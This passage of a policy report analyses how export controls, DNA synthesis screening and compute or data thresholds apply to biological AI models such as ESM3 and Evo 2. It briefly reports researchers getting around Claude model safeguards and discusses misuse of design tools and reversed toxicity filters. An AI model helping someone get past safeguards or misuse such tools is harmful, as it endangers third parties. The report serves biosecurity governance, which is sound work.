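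The weights might still be controlled as technology for some other listed item, such as a toxin. American rules cover technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the technology peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled characteristics. A model trained on proteins from across the tree of life is not peculiar to any one toxin. "Specially designed", the test in many equipment entries, also tends to exclude products developed for general use. A version fine-tuned on unpublished data about a listed pathogen would be a stronger candidate for control.

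Export controls can cover a model's output even if they don't cover the model itself. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that a model trained entirely on public data may combine it into new information about a listed agent. If a public chatbot sent such information to a foreign citizen, its developer might be responsible for an unlicensed export. That gives developers a reason to test their models, although the rule applies to particular answers and doesn't put the model in a regulated class.

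### Publication and fundamental research

Even a new entry for biological models would miss many of them, because the Australia Group exempts software and technology "in the public domain". This covers anything released with no restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. American export rules also don't cover published software and technology, including most material posted on a public website.

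Evo 2 would therefore fall outside export controls. The small version of ESM3 probably would too, although its licensing makes this less clear. Qureshi and colleagues report that ESM3's code and weights have a mix of non-commercial and permissive licences. A non-commercial licence doesn't necessarily prohibit redistribution, but one that did might prevent the model from counting as published.

Fundamental research has its own exemption. In the United States it covers results that researchers intend to publish and haven't agreed to keep secret, so a university group can usually share unpublished work with a foreign colleague. The Australia Group's exemption is narrower. It covers technology from basic scientific research without a specific practical aim, and it doesn't mention software. A model built to design better enzymes might not qualify, but publishing it would still free it from export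 controls.

Because of the publication exemption, a company may need a licence to send a listed model to one laboratory abroad but not to release the same model to everyone. Open release would therefore end export control just as the danger to other people grew.

Export controls generally exempt published information for a practical reason. Licensing each further transfer would burden honest people and stop almost nobody else. But that reasoning applies to copies made after release, and a government could still regulate the first posting. American rules already do this in one case. Since 2020, certain files for making firearms have remained controlled after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A similar exception for biological models would be harder to define, because a protein design needs a lot of laboratory work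 before it becomes a physical object.

### End-use clauses and what the exporter knows

Catch-all clauses cover unlisted items. In the United States, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows that the recipient will use the item for chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. In the EU, an exporter that is aware of such a use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

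These clauses suit a sale to a named customer. A company selling tool B to a buyer with no drug-discovery programme and odd questions about toxicity would have to consider whether to go ahead. Someone who uploads model weights for thousands of strangers to download knows nothing about them. In the United States, the catch-all for items wouldn't apply anyway, because a published model is no longer subject to the export regulations.

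The authorities can send a company an unpublished "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence, which removes any question of whether the company knew. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular customers in China. They often precede broader public rules. But a letter is useful only if the company can decide who gets the item.

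### Transfers at home and access online

An export normally has to cross a border. An American laboratory that gives a model to an American hobbyist has not exported it, and most transfers between EU countries don't need a licence either. The chemists who reversed their toxicity filter did so inside one American company, so they could have needed an export licence only if they had sent the results abroad.

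American export controls apply inside the country in two cases. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Americans also may not provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere, including at home. The second rule depends on what the provider knows, so it works much like the criminal laws against weapons.

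Online access raises a different problem because the model stays on its developer's computers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

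| How someone gets ESM3 | Usual position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Downloads the small version | Outside the rules if it counts as published |
| Uses the large version online | Not an export of the model, on BIS's older opinions |
| Receives private weights abroad | An export, but usually without a licence, as no entry lists the model |
| Receives private weights at home | Not an export, apart from technology or source code given to a foreign national |

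### Attempts to control model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to add AI models to the list through BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which created entry 4E091 for model weights. The letter E means that BIS classed weights as technology rather than software, at least for this entry. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold BIS considered a reasonable stand-in for performance. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad in facilities that used certain American-controlled chips.

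Tools C and D would have been far below the threshold, as under California's law. Open models were exempt in any case, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The second exemption makes sense in terms of uplift, because withholding a closed model achieves little if people can download a better one. But it also meant that one developer's open release exempted every weaker closed model.

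The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody ever enforced the rule. The new regulation controls computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS cites the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction among its reasons. The regulation will probably matter less for biological models, which need far less compute.

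Between those two dates, the government briefly controlled two models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The department was concerned about cybersecurity because researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

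Mayer Brown doubts the letter's legal basis. The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and a clause about foreign military intelligence, but it didn't identify any listed item for which the models were "required". It also treated online access as an export, contrary to the older opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The episode shows how quickly the government can act without a list entry, but the action depended on Anthropic being able to turn the models off. A similar letter to the developer of ESM3 could stop access only to the large version.

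### Controls on the data that models learn from

The January 2025 equipment rule took a less direct approach. Besides flow cytometers, it covers mass spectrometers specially designed to study whole proteins. BIS worried that these instruments could produce large, high-quality datasets that countries of concern might use to train AI for military purposes. Its examples of such purposes include human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and "possibly biological weapons".

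The BIS rule on instruments is the clearest case of an export control aimed at biological AI, and it avoids the problem of publication because an instrument can't be downloaded. It may slow a country that wants to collect new data, but it does little about models trained on decades of public protein and genome data, or about a small group that downloads a finished model. BIS expected the rule to produce about 1,170 more licence applications a year, each taking roughly half an hour of paperwork, not counting the wait for an answer.

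### The case for and against listing biological models

Qureshi and colleagues find no biological AI models on the EU's dual-use list and propose adding them, in addition to changing the AI Act. Their main reason is that the Act covers the EU market, while an export rule would cover models leaving it. In support, they cite the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 briefing, *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*. The briefing calls for compulsory risk assessments by developers of biological tools and international coordination on access to the most sophisticated ones, but not for adding the models to the list.

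One advantage of listing is that an entry could cover a small, specialised model without anyone having to show that it is general-purpose. Governments also already have licensing offices and penalties for violations, and an entry could reach more than 40 countries through the Australia Group. Companies would know the rule in advance, which they don't when it arrives in a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category, 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for models of concern.

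Export control lists are slow to update, though this may be a smaller weakness than critics suggest. The entry for synthesiser software took eleven months from BIS's proposal in November 2020 to the final rule. The United States adopted decisions from the Australia Group's 2023 meetings only in December 2024, in BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). That is too slow for a list of named models, since Epoch AI counted well over a thousand new ones in about two years. An entry based on a technical parameter would need fewer updates, and governments can tighten it. An older Australia Group entry covered synthesisers designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 bases with error rates below 5%. The October 2025 version starts at 500 bases and drops the error condition. DNA length is an obvious property to measure for a synthesiser, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent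 for a protein model.

BIS can also act alone and quickly, as it did with the cytometers, whose entry took effect on the day of publication. But when it does, suppliers in other countries remain free to sell. One commenter on the synthesiser rule raised this point and asked for multilateral controls instead.

The objection from open science is harder to answer. An entry that kept the publication exemption would miss models that anyone can download, but removing the exemption would require scientists to get permission to publish ordinary research tools, which might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information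 policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it didn't rule out later restrictions. That finding concerned large dual-use models and predates much more capable ones, so it is weak evidence about today's risks.

Listing model weights could also hinder safety testing. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that sharing controlled test results with them can already require a licence that takes a month or more. The Commerce Department's rules often require no licence for sharing with citizens of Australia Group countries, but the State Department's rules for military items are much stricter. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such tests. If the weights themselves were listed, a developer might need permission even to let a foreign specialist examine them, so any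 new entry would need an exception for evaluators.

Listing a model has limited effect because models can be copied. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export rules can work only at the right chokepoints. For a biological model, the obvious chokepoint is the period before release. Listing is therefore most promising for powerful models that companies keep private, especially if the likely buyer is a foreign weapons programme. It offers much less protection against an attacker who lives in the same country as the developer, a limit that Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge for the EU.

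### Results for the five tools

| Tool | On a control list? | Main reason it stays outside | When export law could still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scan reader | No | No listed capability | Embargoed destination |
| B: drug-design model | No | No entry for such software | Known weapons use; output about a listed chemical |
| C: ESM3 | No | Small version published; large version used online | Private transfer for a known weapons use; output about a listed agent |
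| D: genome model | No | Published | Fine-tuned private version; output about a listed agent |
| E: general-purpose agent | No, since the withdrawal of 4E091 | Used online | Letter to the developer; output containing controlled information |

Export control gives the correct result for tool A without using patients as a criterion. It also handles tool B better than the AI laws did, because drug companies often keep their models private and deal with customers they can identify, and a catch-all clause works under those conditions. The same company could lose that protection by posting the model online.

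To bring tools C and D under export controls, a government would need both an entry that describes what they can do and an exception to the publication rule for at least the most dangerous models. Tool E complicates this further, because an agent abroad can download tool D and run it there without anyone exporting a controlled item. If the user then orders DNA based on the resulting design, the supplier may be the first company that has to examine what the user is making.

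## What DNA synthesis screening catches and misses

Biology laboratories often buy DNA online. They send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. A screening rule requires the supplier to check both the order and the customer first. Unlike most export controls, such a rule can apply to sales within one country.

To check an order, the supplier first uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences of concern, the stretches of DNA or RNA that screening rules link to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If the software finds a match, a specialist usually reviews the order and asks the customer to show a legitimate need for the material. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and looks for warning signs about the customer or the destination. A supplier that still has doubts can refuse the order and, in the United States,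 contact the FBI.

This kind of rule is meant to protect third parties. The supplier poses no danger to the buyer, and a faulty molecule would probably be safer for everyone else than a working one. Screening therefore addresses deliberate misuse, which the user-centred sum *U* leaves out.

### How the trigger changed

In 2002 American scientists made a working virus from synthetic DNA, without a natural sample. Companies developed voluntary checks over the following years, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

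On 27 November 2009, the US government published its first draft guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. It proposed voluntary checks on orders at least 200 base pairs long. (A base pair is one matched pair of letters in double-stranded DNA.) Companies would flag an order if part of it resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than it resembled anything else. The regulated agents came from two existing legal lists, one for dangerous agents inside the country and one for exports, so companies didn't have to judge danger for themselves. Using these lists also avoided the oddity of restricting an organism's DNA while leaving the organism itself unregulated.

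The final version, in October 2010, dropped the minimum order length but kept the lists. Some commenters had asked for a broader definition, but HHS declined because nobody had objective criteria for recognising dangerous sequences from other organisms.

In 2023 HHS expanded its guidance to cover RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also broadened the definition of a sequence of concern to include sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they come from an unregulated organism. HHS also asked makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, to check sequences before printing and to verify their customers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office.

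The White House's 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. It flagged sequences unique to a regulated organism only if they were known to contribute to harm, whereas earlier guidance had flagged all of them, even those that play no part in disease. In October 2026, the framework would have added harmful sequences from unregulated sources. But in May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump directed officials to revise or replace the framework in Executive Order 14292.

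| US document | Orders covered | What raises a flag | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 draft | Double-stranded DNA of 200 base pairs or more | Closest match is a regulated agent | Voluntary |
| 2010 guidance | All double-stranded DNA | Closest match is a regulated agent | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more | Regulated agents, and other sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity | Voluntary |
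| 2024 framework | 200 nucleotides or more, then 50 | Harmful sequences from regulated agents, then from others | Funding condition, since replaced |
| 2026 policy | DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more | A federal list and algorithm | Funding condition |

### The November 2026 policy

The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will publish the list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

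To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that define sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers itself.

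Benchtop machines need a different rule because no supplier sees what a laboratory prints. The policy requires them to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in a Chinese news story, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones.

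The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, universities have a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no duty under the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy may still affect some of that work, since a supplier with many federally funded customers might find it simpler to screen everyone. But the 75% of research that is federally funded may not account for 75% of the risk, because someone planning an attack doesn't need federal funding.

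Suppliers, like model developers, face an externality because they pay for screening that mostly benefits other people. NTI notes that the policy's preamble recognises that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A supplier with only private customers can continue to skip those safeguards.

The policy could also prove fragile, because a later administration can revise it and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time with no guarantee of funding.

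### Bills in Congress and rules in Europe

Two bipartisan bills could close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen for sequences of concern and verify the customers who order them. The Commerce Department would write the regulations and the list of sequences, paying special attention to those that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential.

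The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them into one law covering all suppliers, resellers and machine makers, regardless of who funds the buyer. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules, and NIST would test screeners against both known and AI-designed sequences. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

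The Senate bill has support from companies that would have to comply with it. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls such support relatively rare, but warns that regulation can entrench large firms, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

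The UK's October 2024 guidance covers suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines. A sequence triggers concern only if it both contributes to harm and matches a UK-regulated agent more closely than anything else, a narrower test than the American definition of 2023. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. Compliance was still voluntary in June 2026, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), and the guidance has nothing comparable to the American threat of lost funding.

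The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed the European Biotech Act. It would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders, check the legitimacy of customers who order sequences of concern, and report suspicious transactions. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The proposal was still under consideration in mid-2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

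The EU's proposed duty depends on what a company sells, regardless of who pays for the research, so it would cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out. But the "biotechnology products of concern" in its screening provisions are physical goods, namely synthetic nucleic acids and the machines that make them, so screening them would not put tool C or D, the protein and genome models, into a regulated class.

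### Known sequences and new designs

A list can include only sequences that someone has already studied, but researchers use tools C and D to propose new ones. Most of these are harmless, and many won't work at all. But if a harmful one did work, a screener might have nothing similar enough to compare it with. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that analysts are concerned about S. 3741's reliance on matching against known sequences, and calls for screening by predicted function as well.

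The 2023 guidance defined sequences of concern by what they do, but it relied on published experiments for evidence of harm or, where there were none, on similarity to a sequence whose function scientists had already verified. A truly new design might have neither kind of evidence. Lawmakers can easily replace a list of names with a description of function, but screeners still need a reliable way to predict function from a sequence.

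In 2010, a US National Academies study found it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about current methods. They favour standards based on what a screening tool can detect rather than which database it uses, and report encouraging results from NIST's work on such tests. Regulators could then demand better performance without rewriting a list each time. But the tests are hard to score, because proving that a new sequence is dangerous could require an experiment that nobody should do.

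Function-based screening could also produce more false alarms. A specialist has to investigate each one, and Epstein and colleagues report that this labour takes up a growing share of costs as DNA gets cheaper. Zakaria and colleagues worry that suppliers in poorer countries will give up on screening if regulators make the most advanced methods a condition of entry. They recommend starting with basic checks and strengthening them over time.

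A program that recognises harmful sequences is itself dual-use, just as a toxicity predictor is. HHS saw a similar danger in databases of harmful sequences, and in 2023 it encouraged work on one only if its developers took measures to prevent misuse. Better screening software may therefore also need controlled access.

Developers of design tools could make screening easier by watermarking their tools' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that adds a watermark to AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier could use the watermark as evidence of where a design came from. But this only works if developers choose to add it, and no screening rule described here requires them to.

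### Whether controlling DNA would be enough

DNA synthesis is where a design becomes physical. Mehta and Hopkins call it the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, citing work that compared it with more than 200 other physical chokepoints. Some readers may conclude that governments should control DNA synthesis and leave software alone.

Screening has real advantages. It works whichever model produced the design, and it also covers people who used no AI. It can still help after a developer has released a model's weights, when export controls and most duties on the developer come too late. It also leaves researchers free to share ordinary tools. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a model, though more than 700 suppliers are known.

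Support is also unusually broad. On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). According to Nextgov, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. AI companies have an interest in a rule that places duties on others, but the DNA companies' support for S. 3741 makes it hard to dismiss the idea as an attempt to shift the burden.

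Supporting synthesis screening is compatible with regulating AI models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for biological AI tools and for synthesis screening. Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one of several imperfect layers, including governance of AI design.

Limited coverage is one reason to want other layers. Only 69 of the roughly 700 known suppliers worldwide, about 10%, have publicly identifiable screening. This probably understates the share of orders that companies screen, because large suppliers are more likely to screen and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. But it is still far below the target for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both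 orders and customers by then, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

A rough calculation, with invented numbers that loosely follow those targets, shows how far screening could go. Suppose that deliberate biological attacks would otherwise kill an expected 100 people a year, and that 80% of this toll comes from attacks that need bought DNA. If 80% of the relevant orders go to a supplier that screens, and screening stops 90% of those, it prevents

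100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6 deaths a year.

That would be a large reduction for one policy, but 42.4 expected deaths would remain. If a new design tool then doubled the underlying toll to 200, screening of the same quality would leave 84.8. If the tool's designs were also harder to recognise, so that screening stopped only half of the orders it examined, 136 would remain, more than the 100 expected before screening began. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and the 80% for orders is generous because an attacker would not choose a supplier at random. But the two kinds of control are hard to separate because a design tool can change both the size of the danger and how well screening works.

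Some critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify even screening. Epstein and colleagues describe one school of thought that considers the requirements largely performative, because funders and institutions already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This argument is reasonable for universities but weaker for private buyers, the group that NSTM-6 omits, because they may have no such oversight.

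Some harms never involve ordering DNA, which is the strongest reason not to rely on DNA screening alone. A toxic small molecule is made through chemistry, so a poisoner who misused tool B would have no DNA order for anyone to check. Forging a digital signature doesn't require one either. Even within biology, Gronvall notes, scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

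### Effects on the five tools

| Tool | Is there a DNA order to check? | What screening can do |
|---|---|---|
| A: scan reader | No | Nothing, and nothing is needed |
| B: drug-design model | No, for small molecules | Nothing about misuse of predicted toxicity |
| C: ESM3 | Usually, if a laboratory makes the protein | Stop a recognisable design or an unsuitable customer |
| D: genome model | Often, if a laboratory makes the design | Stop a recognisable design or an unsuitable customer |
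| E: general-purpose agent | Only if the work leads to one | Check the order and the person behind it |

Screening helps most with tools C and D, which the AI laws and export lists largely miss. It takes place at the point of manufacture and doesn't require the developer to test the model or control who gets it. If the design is new, much depends on checking the customer. That can be done without understanding the sequence, but under the 2023 guidance the fuller review of a customer's legitimacy applied to orders containing sequences of concern, so it still depended partly on recognizing the sequence.

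Screening is also much better suited to preventing misuse than accidents. A well-run laboratory with a good reason for its order should pass both checks and can still make a mistake once the DNA arrives. A supplier's questions might make the hobbyists and new entrants in GovAI's "gray zone" somewhat more careful, but might equally turn away people doing harmless work who have no institution to vouch for them.

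With tool E, an agent could choose a design program, run it and prepare the order, but a certified supplier would still have to verify the customer. Screening is therefore a useful safeguard against an agent that gives a novice the skills of a computational biologist, but it offers no protection when the same agent runs tool B.

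## Using training compute and training data as criteria

The rules examined so far barely cover tool B, the drug-design model, and cover tools C and D mostly when someone orders DNA. A rule for the tools themselves would need a criterion other than intended purpose or generality. The most direct criterion would be what a model can do when tested, but testing requires a finished model and someone qualified to test it. Regulators have therefore looked for an easily checked proxy for capability. The main candidates are the amount of computation a developer uses for training and the data the model learns from. Developers can state both before training begins.

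A criterion should meet four standards:

1. It catches dangerous tools.
2. It spares harmless ones.
3. An outsider can verify it.
4. It is hard to game, so a developer can't leave the regulated class without making the tool less dangerous.

A criterion that catches more of the dangerous tools usually catches more of the harmless ones too. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing some biological models before anyone builds them. They want the trigger for review to capture every model with a substantial misuse risk, but they think most existing models pose no such risk and shouldn't have to wait for a review.

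### Estimating training compute

A developer with good records can calculate a model's training compute accurately. Outsiders have to estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes two main methods. One counts operations, as in the earlier estimates for ESM3. The other multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reach in practice.

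DNABERT, a small DNA model, shows how the hardware method works. Its developers trained it for about 25 days on eight graphics chips. If each chip can perform 2.7 × 10¹³ operations a second and reaches 30% of that speed, the total is

25 × 86,400 × 8 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

Counting operations gives 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two results, about 1.1 × 10²⁰.

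Those two figures are close, but many estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's "confident" label means only a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, so a model with a confident estimate of 5 × 10²² could be on either side of a 10²³ threshold. In June 2025, Epoch AI had estimates for only 147 of the 368 biological models in its database. Someone relying on a published paper often couldn't apply a compute threshold, though an inspector with access to the developer's records could do so fairly easily.

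### Why compute predicts less in biology

Compute thresholds make the most sense for language models, because more training compute has generally made them more capable. Halstead says compute strongly predicts the capabilities of chatbots, but considers it an open question how well it predicts those of biological tools. Even for chatbots, compute predicts capability only roughly, since better data or training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. The amount of compute also doesn't indicate which abilities a model has.

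Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, compares two biological tools that training compute seems to rank incorrectly by hazard. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 645 times fewer. Rivera thinks protein design could create greater hazards than structure prediction, yet only AlphaFold 3 was above the biological threshold in the revoked US order.

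Small models can also compete with large ones on the same task. ProteinGym is a set of public tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations. Rivera found that GEMME, a small, simple model, ranked tenth among the 72 models with results on one group of these tests, ahead of some larger protein language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* likewise reports that larger models don't consistently outperform smaller ones across several classes of biological model.

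Training compute may help to compare models of similar design that do similar work. Epoch AI's early 2024 survey, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, beat smaller models on most of its benchmark tasks. Compute is much less useful for comparing a structure predictor with a design tool, which a general threshold has to do. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

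### How many biological models would cross a threshold

Most of the models in Epoch AI's database are small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI has compute figures for only a small share of them, and these range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. It is therefore impossible to count exactly how many models exceed each threshold, but the published estimates give a minimum for specialised biological models.

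| Threshold | Biological models known to exceed it |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least four: xTrimoPGLM-100B, AlphaFold 3, the large ESM3 and Evo 2 |
| 10²⁴ | At least one: Evo 2, and possibly the large ESM3 |
| 10²⁵ | None known |

In early 2024, Epoch AI knew of one biological model trained with more than 10²³ operations and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of that threshold. Developers have probably trained some successors above it since then without publishing enough detail to estimate their compute. Even so, a threshold of 10²³ would exclude most harmless models mainly because it would exclude almost all biological models.

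Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of two- to sixfold. At that rate, starting from Evo 2 in February 2025, the largest biological model would have reached 10²⁵ operations around April 2026 and would reach 10²⁶ in early 2028. Epoch AI's 2026 database contains no reported figure as high as 10²⁵ for a specialised biological model, so growth may have slowed or developers may not have disclosed their largest runs.

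### Why a fixed threshold becomes less accurate

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²³ operations to train today and the requirement halves every year. After three years it would take 5 × 10²², and a developer could build a model with that ability without crossing a 10²³ threshold.

As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed training-compute threshold. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations by spring 2024, most of them language models. They suggested that thresholds may need to rise if regulators want to keep following the most advanced models. But a single threshold can't be raised for this reason and also lowered to account for more efficient training.

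Compute thresholds also handle fine-tuning poorly, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database were made this way, including 58 based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Fine-tuning can add very little compute. For DNABERT, Epoch AI lists about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations of fine-tuning, less than a two-thousandth of the model's total. A rule that counts only the new training would miss almost every fine-tuned model. Including the original training, as California does, solves this but also covers every harmless adaptation of a large model.

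Compute is an even worse guide when someone combines several small models. Training ten models the size of RFdiffusion would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations in total, a fiftieth of the 10²³ threshold, regardless of what the models could do together. The September 2026 benchmark *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests how well language models operate protein-design tools. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts at reasoning about the work and interpreting results. The benchmark measured computer work rather than laboratory work, but its results support the concern that tool E adds abilities that no single model's compute would reveal. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends assessing what data, models and other components can do together.

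The revoked US order set a lower threshold for biological models, but Epoch AI noticed that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still avoid that threshold by adding enough ordinary text to make up most of the training data. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that policymakers consider the kind of data as well as the amount. A rule could cover any model trained on certain sensitive data, whatever share of the total they make up.

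### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., February 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels don't correspond to the biosafety levels used for laboratories, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
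|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users, with hardware keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses harmful to people | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
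| BDL-4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

A secure research environment lets researchers run code on data they cannot download, and they can take away only results that pass a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained there.

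Some of these controls are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a watermark intact when someone edits the data, and that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible. Secure environments would also need enough computing power to train AI models, which is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

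The higher levels mostly concern data on what a pathogen does, known as functional data, rather than its genetic sequence. A model may struggle to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone because cells and whole organisms are so complex. A small set of laboratory measurements could therefore add more risk than a very large collection of sequences.

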